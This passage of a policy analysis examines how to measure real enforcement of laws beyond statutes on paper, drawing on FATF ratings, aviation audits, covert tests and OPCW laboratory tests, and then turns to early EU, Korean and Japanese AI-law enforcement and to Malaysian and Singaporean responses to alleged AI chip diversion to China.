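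One defence is to score enforcement separately from law, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. A government can also game the enforcement score, for example by prosecuting a few easy cases, but faking a year of inspections is harder than copying a statute.

### Empty gesture or first step

A country that has passed a law but doesn't enforce it may have stopped there or may still be moving toward enforcement, so Chayes and Chayes warn that a snapshot can mislead. They point out that some governments joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of obeying them, but that these treaties later helped inspire the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe. Officials who want to enforce a law can likewise make use of one passed years earlier by a government that had no intention of enforcing it.

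That example depends on citizens who wanted the rights on paper and could demand them. Very few people will protest because their country doesn't check imports of thiodiglycol. A better parallel may be primary education in India, where millions of parents wanted teachers to turn up and a large national programme, begun in 2001, brought more money, training and enrolment. Pritchett and colleagues report that 48% of rural teachers in the surveyed states were absent in 1996, and that preliminary results for 2008 again showed 48%.

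So the optimistic reading shouldn't be the default for the weakest states, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. None of these studies follows a group of countries from the year they passed a weapons law to the year they first enforced it. Researchers would need yearly data starting before the law passed, such as the share of import reports that officials compare with customs entries. The figures below are invented.

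| Reading | Two years before the law | One year after | Five years after | Ten years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law is an empty gesture | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The law is a first step | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The law confirms existing practice | 40% | 45% | 45% | 50% |

Researchers need a baseline from before the law was passed, as they do when studying assistance, because officials may already have been doing what the law requires, as in the third row. Kenya filed its declarations on time although the OPCW had no Kenyan legislation on record, so it might fit that row if it passed a law.

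Comparing states with old laws to states with new ones in a single year would be quicker but much less reliable, because the early adopters include many rich countries that would have enforced their laws quickly anyway. A better approach would use accidents of timing, such as the elections that sometimes delay these bills. If two similar countries had bills ready in the same year and an election delayed one, the difference between the countries over the next few years would be decent evidence of the law's effect.

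The optimistic reading can be tested only if it comes with a deadline. If a state with a new law has a 10% chance each year of starting to enforce it, about 35% of such states would still have done nothing after ten years (0.9^10), so one idle state would prove very little. But out of 23 states that passed their laws ten years ago, we would expect only about eight to be idle. If 20 were, it would be hard to keep calling those laws a first step toward enforcement.

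## Outside assessments, covert tests and proficiency tests

Outsiders can check whether a country enforces its laws by visiting and judging how well its controls work, or by planting a test case and seeing whether anyone catches it. Following new laws for ten years would also give a good answer, but more slowly. Finance and aviation have the most experience with visits. Tests are less common, but researchers and auditors have used them on company formation, radioactive materials and chemical laboratories.

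### Two ratings for each country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Just over 200 countries and territories have committed to its 40 recommendations. Experts from other governments visit each country or territory in turn and give it two sets of ratings.

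| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ratings | 40, one for each recommendation | 11, one for each outcome |
| What assessors judge | Whether the required laws, powers and offices exist | Whether the country achieves the outcome in practice |
| Satisfactory grades | Compliant, largely compliant | High, substantial |
| Unsatisfactory grades | Partially compliant, non-compliant | Moderate, low |

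"Moderate" sounds like a pass, but FATF defines it as needing major improvements.

Under FATF's *Methodology* (2022), assessors check technical compliance against a list of criteria for each recommendation. For effectiveness, they use a set of questions to reach an overall judgement, so a country with several small weaknesses can still get a high rating. Assessors cannot give credit for a bill that parliament hasn't passed by the end of their visit.

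The country also has to prove that its system works. If it doesn't produce the evidence, assessors must conclude that the system is ineffective. In the 1540 matrix, by contrast, missing information leaves a blank field that counts neither for nor against the state. FATF's rule gives governments a strong reason to keep records of what their officials do. But a country whose officials work well and keep poor records can also get a poor rating, which is more likely where offices are small. That seems acceptable, because an outsider has no other way to tell such a country from one that does nothing.

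### What assessors ask about proliferation financing

The eleventh outcome is that people and firms involved in the spread of weapons of mass destruction can't raise, move or use money. Assessors' six main questions are whether the government's agencies work together, how well the country understands the risk of sanctions evasion, how quickly it applies United Nations sanctions, whether it finds the assets of listed people and their agents, whether banks and other businesses comply, and whether supervisors check that they do.

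Suppose the Security Council lists a trading company that has an account in another firm's name at a bank in Tamarind's country. Assessors could ask when the ministry told the banks, when the bank froze the account, and how it discovered who was behind the other firm. FATF suggests evidence such as the value of frozen assets, the time between a listing and a freeze, the number of checks on banks, and the penalties for banks that broke the rules.

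Some of this evidence, such as the value of frozen assets, has the same weakness as a count of violations. The *Methodology* warns assessors to read such figures critically, be wary of comparing countries, and remember that more activity doesn't always bring better results.

The time between a UN listing and the freeze is a better measure, because every country receives the same listing on the same day and nobody has to estimate how many listings the authorities failed to notice. Each listing works a little like a seeded test that the Security Council gives every country, except that the authorities know about it.

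We would still learn little about Tamarind from a good rating on this outcome. FATF defines proliferation financing risk narrowly, as the risk that somebody breaches or evades the UN's financial sanctions, or that a country doesn't apply them. If Tamarind's secret buyer isn't on a UN list, the assessment doesn't cover the payment for the missing 15 tonnes.

The rating may also credit a government for caution that its firms show for other reasons. Rietbroek (2022), of a professional association for sanctions specialists, quotes the political scientist Thomas Biersteker as saying that many large firms apply sanctions without waiting for their own country's law, because they fear the US Treasury office that enforces American sanctions. A bank in Tamarind's country that needs dollars might freeze an account within hours while the local ministry does nothing.

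### The gap between the two ratings

FATF has published both ratings for enough countries to measure the gap between law and practice. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) covered 120 countries and territories assessed since 2013. About 76% of the technical ratings were satisfactory, compared with 21% of the effectiveness ratings. (The summary describes the first figure as 76% of countries, but a note to the chart suggests that both are averages across ratings.)

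| Group | Satisfactory on technical compliance | Satisfactory on effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members, mostly large economies | 85% | 43% |
| Members of its regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

The first group's technical score, which rates its laws, is 12 percentage points higher than the second group's, but its effectiveness score, which rates results, is three times as high. Counting laws would therefore miss most of the difference between the two groups.

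On company ownership, 52% of countries had adequate laws and 9% were effective. On proliferation financing, 48% of FATF members and 18% of the others had a satisfactory rating, or about a quarter of the 120 countries. VinciWorks' *FATF seeks a stronger global response to proliferation financing and sanctions* gives a later FATF figure of 16%. The figure may have fallen only because FATF's regional bodies had assessed more poor countries by then. Many countries also lacked the laws in this area. In a sample of 59 countries, only 34% put UN listings into effect without delay.

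A new round of assessments began in 2024. According to FATF (2026), it places more emphasis on results and gives relevant countries a roadmap of actions with deadlines. FATF says the round will last six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten on average. By late May 2026, *Consolidated assessment ratings* (FATF, 2026) listed ratings for seven countries.

| Country | Satisfactory technical ratings, out of 40 | Satisfactory effectiveness ratings, out of 11 | Rating for stopping proliferation financing |
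|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 | High |
| Italy | 36 | 8 | Substantial |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 | Substantial |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 | Moderate |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 | Substantial |
| Austria | 39 | 3 | Moderate |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 | Moderate |

Together these countries have satisfactory grades on 93% of the technical ratings and 56% of the effectiveness ratings. The gap is smaller than in 2022, but results from seven fairly rich countries can't show that the world has improved.

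Austria and Latvia are the most useful pair to compare because their laws earned the same number of satisfactory ratings, but Latvia did well on ten outcomes and Austria on three. All seven countries have a satisfactory rating for their laws on proliferation sanctions, yet three fall short in practice. Malaysia has no unsatisfactory technical ratings. FinTech Global's *Malaysia’s AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025* notes that some of its ownership rules were too new for FATF to judge their full effect, which may explain part of the gap between its laws and its results.

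Different assessors may also have different standards. Latvia and Serbia, which a Council of Europe committee assessed, together got satisfactory grades on 17 of 22 outcomes. The other five countries got them on a combined 26 of 55. Latvia and Serbia may be better, or their assessors may be more lenient. Having two teams separately rate the same evidence for a few countries would show how much the grades depend on the assessor.

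Belgium's result is striking after the Antwerp prosecution, but FATF was assessing the country's whole system for fighting financial crime. ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025) reports that FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, praised Belgium's new laws and asked for more work to "put policies into practice".

### Complaints about the ratings

FATF itself wrote in 2022 that many countries still adopt laws as a box-ticking exercise and don't focus on results. Governments also prepare for the assessors' visit. In the sample of 59 countries, nearly two thirds had completed their national risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, which often left little time to act on it.

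Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness* (2018) that the effectiveness ratings have the same fault, because many of them measure activity rather than the effect on crime. FATF's own report supports much of this criticism, since it describes the ratings as covering "actual outputs" such as investigations, prosecutions, convictions and asset recovery. A country could convict hundreds of launderers a year while the amount of laundered money grew.

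In FATF's defence, nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so assessors have to use what they can observe. Judging whether prosecutors pursue the right cases is still much closer to measuring enforcement than judging the penal code is. FATF's new rules also make the ratings harder to game, because a country can't expect a better grade for listing minor cases that have little to do with its main risks. This partly addresses Goodhart's law, though officials may still save their best cases for the year of the visit.

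Critics also object to the cost. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Pol estimated that the controls recover less than 0.1% of criminal money and that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recover. Recovered money doesn't capture the full benefit, since the controls may also deter crime. Most of the spending also comes from following the rules, so countries would bear it even if nobody rated them.

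A small ministry may have to take its few specialists off their normal work to collect evidence for the visits' 51 ratings, and it will have to do so more often under the new cycle. To limit the burden, FATF will have assessors revisit a technical rating only when the country's law, regulations or institutions, or the FATF standard, have changed. Assessors can also look less closely at low-risk areas.

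The most serious objection is that the pressure falls harder on poor countries. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. A large economy with a bad rating usually has less to fear. Under the criteria in the 2022 report, nine weak effectiveness ratings put a country under review only if at least two of them are "low". Belgium had nine weak ratings, but all were "moderate", so it did not meet this test.

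The United States is a clearer example. FATF's assessors visited in March 2026 (FATF, 2026). *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* (Appel, 2026) reports that the assessors found the country falling short in countering money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. The consequence so far is "enhanced follow-up", which means more frequent reporting to FATF.

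FATF's defenders can point out that rich countries do get better effectiveness ratings on average, so a fair process would still list more poor ones. The list has also included European countries, including two of the four removed in October (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*). By 2022 FATF had publicly named over 80 countries, and over 60 of them had made the required changes. In 2024 it also agreed to stop prioritising the least developed countries for review unless they posed a significant risk.

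These changes answer part of the objection. But a rating with financial consequences will always encourage governments to argue with the assessors, and it will hurt small economies more than large ones. An arms control body could publish effectiveness ratings without any list, although it might then get fewer reforms.

### Aviation audits and an index built from public sources

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees the safety of its airlines, airports and air traffic control. Its auditors work through hundreds of questions, grouped under eight "critical elements". Five of these concern what a state sets up: its basic law, detailed regulations, aviation authority, qualified staff, and technical guidance. The other three concern what the authority then does: licensing pilots and airlines, inspecting them, and making them fix the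 problems inspectors find.

If a country's regulations require regular airline inspections but its authority has no inspection reports to show auditors, the country loses marks for surveillance even though its law is adequate. The score is the percentage of applicable questions answered satisfactorily, which leaves less room for judgement than a FATF rating.

ICAO publishes an overall score and a score for each element, and the separate scores matter more. Suppose a country scores 95% on the five elements for setting up safety oversight and 40% on the three for carrying it out. With equal weights, its overall score would be 74%, which sounds respectable even though the country barely inspects its airlines.

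The ICAO model would transfer well to chemical controls, because an auditor could ask a national authority for records of its last ten visits to importers and what happened afterwards. Such an audit shows whether officials do their work, but not whether they would notice a carefully hidden fault. Researchers can check whether countries with low aviation scores have more plane crashes, because crashes are hard to conceal, but nobody can do the same check for smuggled chemicals.

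ICAO and FATF both need a country's cooperation to assess it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington non-profit that studies nuclear proliferation, instead uses public sources for its *Peddling Peril Index*. The index ranks about 200 countries and territories on their controls over trade in goods useful for weapons. Its five headings are international commitments, legislation, the ability to monitor and detect trade, the ability to prevent proliferation financing, and enforcement.

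The institute needs nobody's permission, so it can include North Korea in the index and criticise any government. But public sources favour countries that publish a lot. A customs service that stops ten shipments without announcing them may score worse than one that stops two and announces both. The institute also has to decide how to weight the headings, and whether a case like the one in Antwerp counts for or against a country. Some of the index's evidence on financing comes from FATF's assessments, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. The index is useful for choosing which countries to examine more closely, but it can't show what happens at a particular port.

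### An experiment on anonymous companies

FATF's standards require countries to make sure the authorities can find out who really owns a company. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how they tested whether the firms that set up companies for clients check who the owners are.

They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 such firms in 182 countries, posing as customers who wanted to form a company. They randomly chose which version of the request each firm received. Some were neutral, while others mentioned the international rules, offered extra money for confidentiality, or suggested a risk of corruption or terrorism.

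Firms did not ask for proper identification in 48% of their replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity documents. Reminding firms of the rules made no detectable difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering extra money made firms less likely to insist on certified documents. These comparisons are strong because the email versions were randomly assigned, so the firms that received different versions were otherwise alike on average.

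Official reputation did not predict well what firms did. The researchers calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, before one offered an untraceable company.

| Location of the firms | Average number to approach |
|---|---|
| Tax havens | About 25 |
| Developing countries | About 12 |
| Rich countries | About 8 |

So the places with the worst reputation for secrecy were the strictest, and rich countries were the laxest. Years of outside pressure on tax havens may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it because nobody can randomly assign a firm to a country.

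For the United States, FATF's ratings fit the experiment better than reputation did. In 2016 its assessors gave the country the lowest grade on company ownership for both law and practice. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and FATF raised the technical rating to "largely compliant" in 2024. The next year the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting. Pycraft (2026) reports in *FATF US evaluation 2026* that the effectiveness rating is again "low". Anyone who looked only at the 2024 technical rating would have expected a large improvement.

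The experiment measured what firms do, which is what the laws and the supervisors are supposed to change. It therefore tests the whole system without relying on a government's account, but it can't show which part failed. A firm may ignore the rules because the law is weak, because no inspector visits, or because its staff haven't read them. Many firms never replied, which could mean that they were cautious or that they were too busy to answer. The researchers didn't complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails also date from before many of today's ownership rules, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

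### Covert checks on radioactive materials

GAO, the US auditor that criticised the missing baselines in export control assistance, has tested a government licensing system in a similar way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and many American states license the companies that buy radioactive materials for medicine and industry. A terrorist could use some of these materials in a "dirty bomb".

In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had granted a licence for radioactive materials to a company GAO had invented. The Commission then tightened its procedures, but when GAO tried three more applications for a 2016 report, officials refused two and granted one. For a 2022 report GAO tested sellers of radioactive materials, and two companies sold it material it had no right to buy.

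These results are hard to dispute because GAO knew every application was false, so each licence issued was a definite failure. The tests also led to changes, and repeat tests showed that the changes had not fully worked.

But they don't provide a reliable failure rate. One failure in three attempts fits a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91% (95% confidence interval). Even an office that caught three false applications out of three might have a detection rate as low as 37%. If it caught 30 out of 30, the rate would probably be at least 90%.

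The same arithmetic would apply to tests of AI inspectors. Thirty tests may disrupt one office's real work, but a treaty body could spread them over several years or across similar offices in different countries.

GAO also tested only licensing and sales, not whether police would find stolen material or whether hospitals guard their supplies. GAO works for Congress, which has authority over the agencies GAO tests, but no treaty body could send false applications to a foreign government without that government's consent. A minister could still agree in advance to a number of tests over the year without telling the officials who handle applications the dates.

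### How the OPCW tests laboratories

Chemical weapons control already has a regular test with known answers, but it is for laboratories. When OPCW inspectors collect samples that they can't fully analyse on site, they send them to "designated" laboratories in member states. In 2024, two such laboratories analysed samples that Ukraine had collected after a reported attack in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The OPCW reported that both found the riot control agent CS.

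To qualify, a laboratory needs formal accreditation for this kind of work and good grades in the OPCW's proficiency tests. In each test, the organisers add chemicals to materials such as soil or water and send samples to the laboratories, which aren't told which chemicals to look for. The laboratories have 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals and report the evidence for each.

A laboratory that finds and properly documents everything gets an A, and one that misses something gets a lower grade. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that wasn't there fails. Without this rule, a laboratory could avoid ever missing a nerve agent by claiming to find them in every sample. In a real case, a false finding could also lead to an unfounded accusation against a government. Any seeded test of customs officers would likewise need to include some legitimate shipments, or officers could get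 full marks by stopping everything.

To be designated, a laboratory needs at least two As and a B in its three most recent tests. It then has to keep taking part. If its results fall below the standard, the OPCW can suspend it and send it no samples until its grades recover, and it can also lose its designation. The list of designated laboratories can therefore shrink, unlike the count of states with complete laws.

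Repeated testing also reduces the role of luck. A mediocre laboratory with, say, a 50% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B on each test would meet the standard in a given set of three tests about 35% of the time. It might well qualify once, but it would probably not stay on the list for long.

The OPCW helps weaker laboratories prepare. It says it ran 17 laboratory courses for 209 people from 58 states in the year to August 2025, including training for the tests. It also pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones. Britain, Germany and Spain have paid for projects to improve laboratories in Africa and Latin America.

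Africa long had no designated laboratory, but the OPCW has now designated one in Algeria that had received this kind of assistance. To be designated, the laboratory had to identify unknown chemicals to the same standard as laboratories in Germany or the United States. Its designation is some of the best evidence in the field that an assisted institution can do its job, and is much stronger evidence than trainees' opinions of a course.

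It is weaker evidence that the assistance caused the result. Algeria also needed its own chemists, equipment and money, and a government willing to enter the tests year after year. The test results could help settle this, because they include grades from before the training and grades of laboratories that received no training. The OPCW could publish such a comparison without naming the laboratories.

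The proficiency tests also cover only the laboratory's work. The chemists know that they are taking a test, so they can assign their best people to it, and the samples are delivered to them. At a port, customs officers first have to choose which drums to open. If they sample 2% of chemical shipments at random, even a perfect laboratory will help them catch only about 2% of the illegal ones. To test the rest of the system, examiners would have to put the unknown sample in a drum at the port and see whether it reached the laboratory.

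## How AI rules on paper compare with enforcement so far

Nobody yet runs repeated tests of AI regulators like the ones for chemical laboratories, and most AI rules are less than two years old. But we can already compare what the rules require with what officials have done in the European Union, which has a broad AI law, and in Malaysia and Singapore, which have faced alleged diversions of AI chips.

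### Who polices the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI products sold in the EU. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and sets separate rules for companies that make general-purpose models. By 2 August 2025, each of the 27 member states had to set penalties and name at least one market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products before sale.

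A week before that deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that most states were behind schedule. Many had announced nothing or had not put their choice into law. Progress was slow after that, according to counts by Technology's Legal Edge in *Ready, set, regulate* (2025), the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

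| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 of 27 states had a single point of contact |
| March 2026 | 8 of 27 were on the European Commission's list of contact points |
| June 2026 | 9 had named both authorities, 12 had gone part of the way, 6 had named none |

The rows count slightly different things, so the rise from eight to nine may not be real. The group of twelve also combines states that have appointed one authority with states that have only announced a plan or drafted a bill.

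By this measure, rich European governments look much worse than the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, all but one of which have a national authority. Time probably explains much of the difference, because the Convention has been in force since 1997. AI enforcement is also harder to assign, because data protection offices, product safety agencies and financial regulators can all claim part of it. Pinto's study found that the early plans split market surveillance among several bodies. A late designation may therefore reflect a dispute between ministries over real responsibilities, and a government that designated an authority promptly may only have given an existing office another title.

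A country can also name an authority for some rules and not others. In August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor, although chatbots now had to tell users they were talking to AI. Yet in 2025 Denmark had been among the first countries to pass a law implementing the Act. The most likely explanation is that the law covered only the rules then in force, mainly the bans.

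National offices have had fairly little to enforce. They have been able to penalise banned uses since August 2025, but the main high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying those rules to as late as December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. The change was still awaiting adoption in April 2026, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026). Whether or not it is adopted, we cannot judge a national office's ability from a lack of high-risk cases in its first year.

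None of the three counts includes staff, investigations or fines.

### The Commission's first months of enforcement

The Commission itself polices the companies that make general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

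The unit that would evaluate the models had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 1 September the Commission sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes these requests as the first enforcement actions under the new powers, which implies that the Commission had not fined anyone under them by early October.

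Sending the letters within a month was quick. But a letter yields a company's own account, much as the OPCW's questionnaire yields a government's. Testing a model to check that account is harder, and the unit has roughly one person per company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The complaint about resourcing seems fair on these numbers, but the one about pace is premature, since two months would be a short time for any regulator to complete a case.

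The AI Act's notification requirement closely resembles a treaty declaration. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks once it has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, or knows that it will. So the Commission learns about large training runs mainly from the companies that carry them out. A company that trained such a model without notifying the Commission would be in the same position as Tamarind.

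The EU's record can show whether officials are able to evaluate a known model, but it will show much less about whether they could find a secret training run. A company selling a model in Europe has to be visible to customers, which helps the regulator find it. An agreement that capped training would also have to deal with a developer that never releases its model and may have a government's help.

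### Laws in South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and lets the science ministry demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to correct a breach. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. That is negligible for a large developer, so the inspections and orders matter more.

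The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. This is a reasonable way to introduce a complicated law, but it means that a total of zero fines in 2026 would reflect the grace period and couldn't be used to judge Korean companies or inspectors. The number of inspections would be a more useful measure of enforcement, although the ministry said it would also use inspections sparingly at first.

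Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, and it expects them to cooperate. A tally of countries with a national AI law would count Japan and South Korea equally, although only South Korea can punish a company that ignores its inspectors.

### Malaysia's permit for chips

Chip controls are a better guide to treaty verification than product rules, because enforcing them requires officials to track goods across borders. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of high-performance AI chips to China. Traders can evade the restrictions by buying chips for a data centre in another country and then sending them to China.

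On 14 July 2025, after allegations of such smuggling, Malaysia began to require a permit for all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips if they are of US origin. The trade ministry (MITI) announced the requirement, effective immediately, in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025). If Malaysia were being scored on its laws, it would have gained a provision that day.

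The legal basis is weaker than the announcement suggests. The chips were not on Malaysia's list of controlled goods, so the ministry relied on a "catch-all" section of the country's Strategic Trade Act. That section requires 30 days' notice before someone exports an unlisted item that they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, will be misused. A trader caught without a permit might argue that it suspected nothing, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. The ministry said it was reviewing whether to add the chips to the list, which would remove most of this problem.

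There is a bigger gap in the import rules. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres do not have to say who their end users are (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Suppose companies bring in 25,000 chips and customs issues permits for 1,000 to leave. The other 24,000 should still be in Malaysia, and inspectors could count them. Without a record of how many chips came in, officials can't calculate how many should remain.

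On 1 December 2026, more than 16 months after the permit rule began, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted to parliament that "we don't even know who are importing these chips" and asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's customers (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they lacked proper records.

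Malaysia deserves some leniency. No agreement provides exporters' declarations for AI chips, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for scheduled chemicals, and Americans hold most of the sales records. Malaysia's request for a list is an attempt to get the same information one country at a time.

Even a perfect import register would not record Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Malaysia, which is part of what worries the US government. A Chinese company that rents chips over the internet needs no export permit, because the chips do not move. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Nvidia may therefore know more than the Malaysian government about Chinese use of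 Malaysia's data centres.

### What Malaysia did when a case arose

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that allegedly diverted Nvidia chips to China, tested the permit rule. On 10 November 2026, after press revelations about Megaspeed's former chief executive, Johari said the company's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request.

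Three days later his ministry clarified that it had not cleared either company. Officials had made "verification visits" to data centres where Speedmatrix rents space, but the ministry called these part of its regular monitoring. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) reports that the ministry was working with customs to find out whether any imported chips had left the country illegally. So Malaysia does send officials to data centres, which a count of laws would not show. But the visits had evidently not settled whether the chips were still there. A count of visits would be poor evidence of verification unless officials also recorded what they counted.

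On 19 November, Alhadjri and Zain (2026) reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* that a deputy minister had announced a review of chip shipments. The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026), along with six related firms. Malaysia then ordered the operators of its 117 approved data centre projects not to host the seven companies, lease capacity to them or do business with them. Such an order is fairly easy to follow because it names the companies, but it is much harder to find a company like Megaspeed before another government blacklists it.

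The long delay before this burst of activity could reflect a lack of capacity or will. The missing import records support the first explanation. But data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, so strict checks could also be expensive. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim promised to enforce export laws but refused to bar Chinese companies from investing.

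Malaysia is also enforcing restrictions that another country designed for its own purposes, so its record may understate what it would do under a treaty that it helped negotiate and that gave it something in return.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore has no comparable rule, but it has gone further with its servers case. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Prosecutors have instead used ordinary fraud law. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three executives of the Aperia group of companies told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia.

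The police first charged three men in February 2025. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that by July 2026 they had charged a fourth person and four companies, seized about S$1 million and blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. In November they charged a fifth person, a director of a firm that allegedly helped buy 917 of the servers from Aperia in 41 transactions. *Nvidia chips fraud* (AsiaOne, 2026) puts the total at five people and six companies. These are charges, not convictions, and nobody has publicly established where the servers ended up.

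The sources disagree about how the case began. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that it came to light after a US investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bought restricted chips through third parties. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the police investigation followed an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from any country. The minister was in a better position to know, though American scrutiny at the time may have encouraged the police to take the tip seriously. In both versions, the problem was found by something other than a routine check, as was the case with the public exposure of the Antwerp exports.

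| | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permit needed for US AI chips to leave, since July 2025 | No enforcement of other countries' unilateral export controls |
| Law used | Strategic Trade Act | Ordinary fraud law |
| What prompted action | Allegations of smuggling, then the Megaspeed revelations | An anonymous tip-off, by the minister's account |
| Position in late November 2026 | Officials checking whether chips had left illegally | Five people and six companies charged |

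A score based on chip laws would rank Malaysia above Singapore, even though Singapore has done more enforcement so far. However, Singapore also had an early tip, and Malaysia may still bring charges.

Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed has been much less successful. It began in February 2025, when the police wanted to know whether servers had been sent on from Malaysia, contrary to what companies had declared. They could not answer this from Singapore's records alone. They asked for American help in July 2025 because Super Micro was cooperating only to a limited extent, and repeated the request several times from September, but had received little in response by November 2026. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence relating to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing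 inaccurate information and barred her from returning. The six other people under investigation have all been outside Singapore since the investigation began.

Singapore and Malaysia also give different accounts of the requests. The Singaporean ministry says it sought information from the United States and "other destination jurisdictions". Anwar said on 13 November that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if Singapore asked informally, or asked someone else. But the servers went to Malaysia, so a chip treaty would need a clearer channel for requests, with a record of who asked for what and when the answer came.

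On 24 June 2025, the US export control bureau also carried out a "post-shipment verification" at Megaspeed, a visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer said they would be. The visit was voluntary, and Huang was present. Singapore's ministry says this was the first sign of American interest in the company, so the two governments had been looking at the same firm without either knowing that the other was. The blacklisting came 17 months later. In an annual total of American checks abroad, this visit would count as one completed check. Its result would be far more informative, but it isn't public.

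Singapore and the United States now say they are working together on chip export enforcement. Singaporean authorities are checking end users and documents, according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026).

### How many chips get through

To judge whether these cases are a large or small part of the problem, we would need to know how many chips smugglers move. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relied largely on public reports of smuggling and on judgments about how much those reports missed, and it is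 too wide to be used to measure enforcement.

The Singapore case could have exposed most of the chip smuggling to China in 2024 or almost none of it, depending on how many chips were smuggled. The case involved 917 servers, which held about 7,300 chips if each had eight, as is common for servers of this kind. If all of them went to China in 2024, which prosecutors have not shown, they would make up about 73% of the smuggled chips on the lowest estimate, 5% on the median, and 2% if the true number was 300,000.

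Even the low end of the estimate is thousands of chips, so a country on a likely route that reports no suspicious shipments should probably not assume that it has none. But the estimate covers the whole flow into China and doesn't separate out the part that passes through Malaysia or Singapore, so it can't be used to calculate either government's detection rate. The estimate might also rise from one year to the next because journalism improved.

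### What AI readiness indices count

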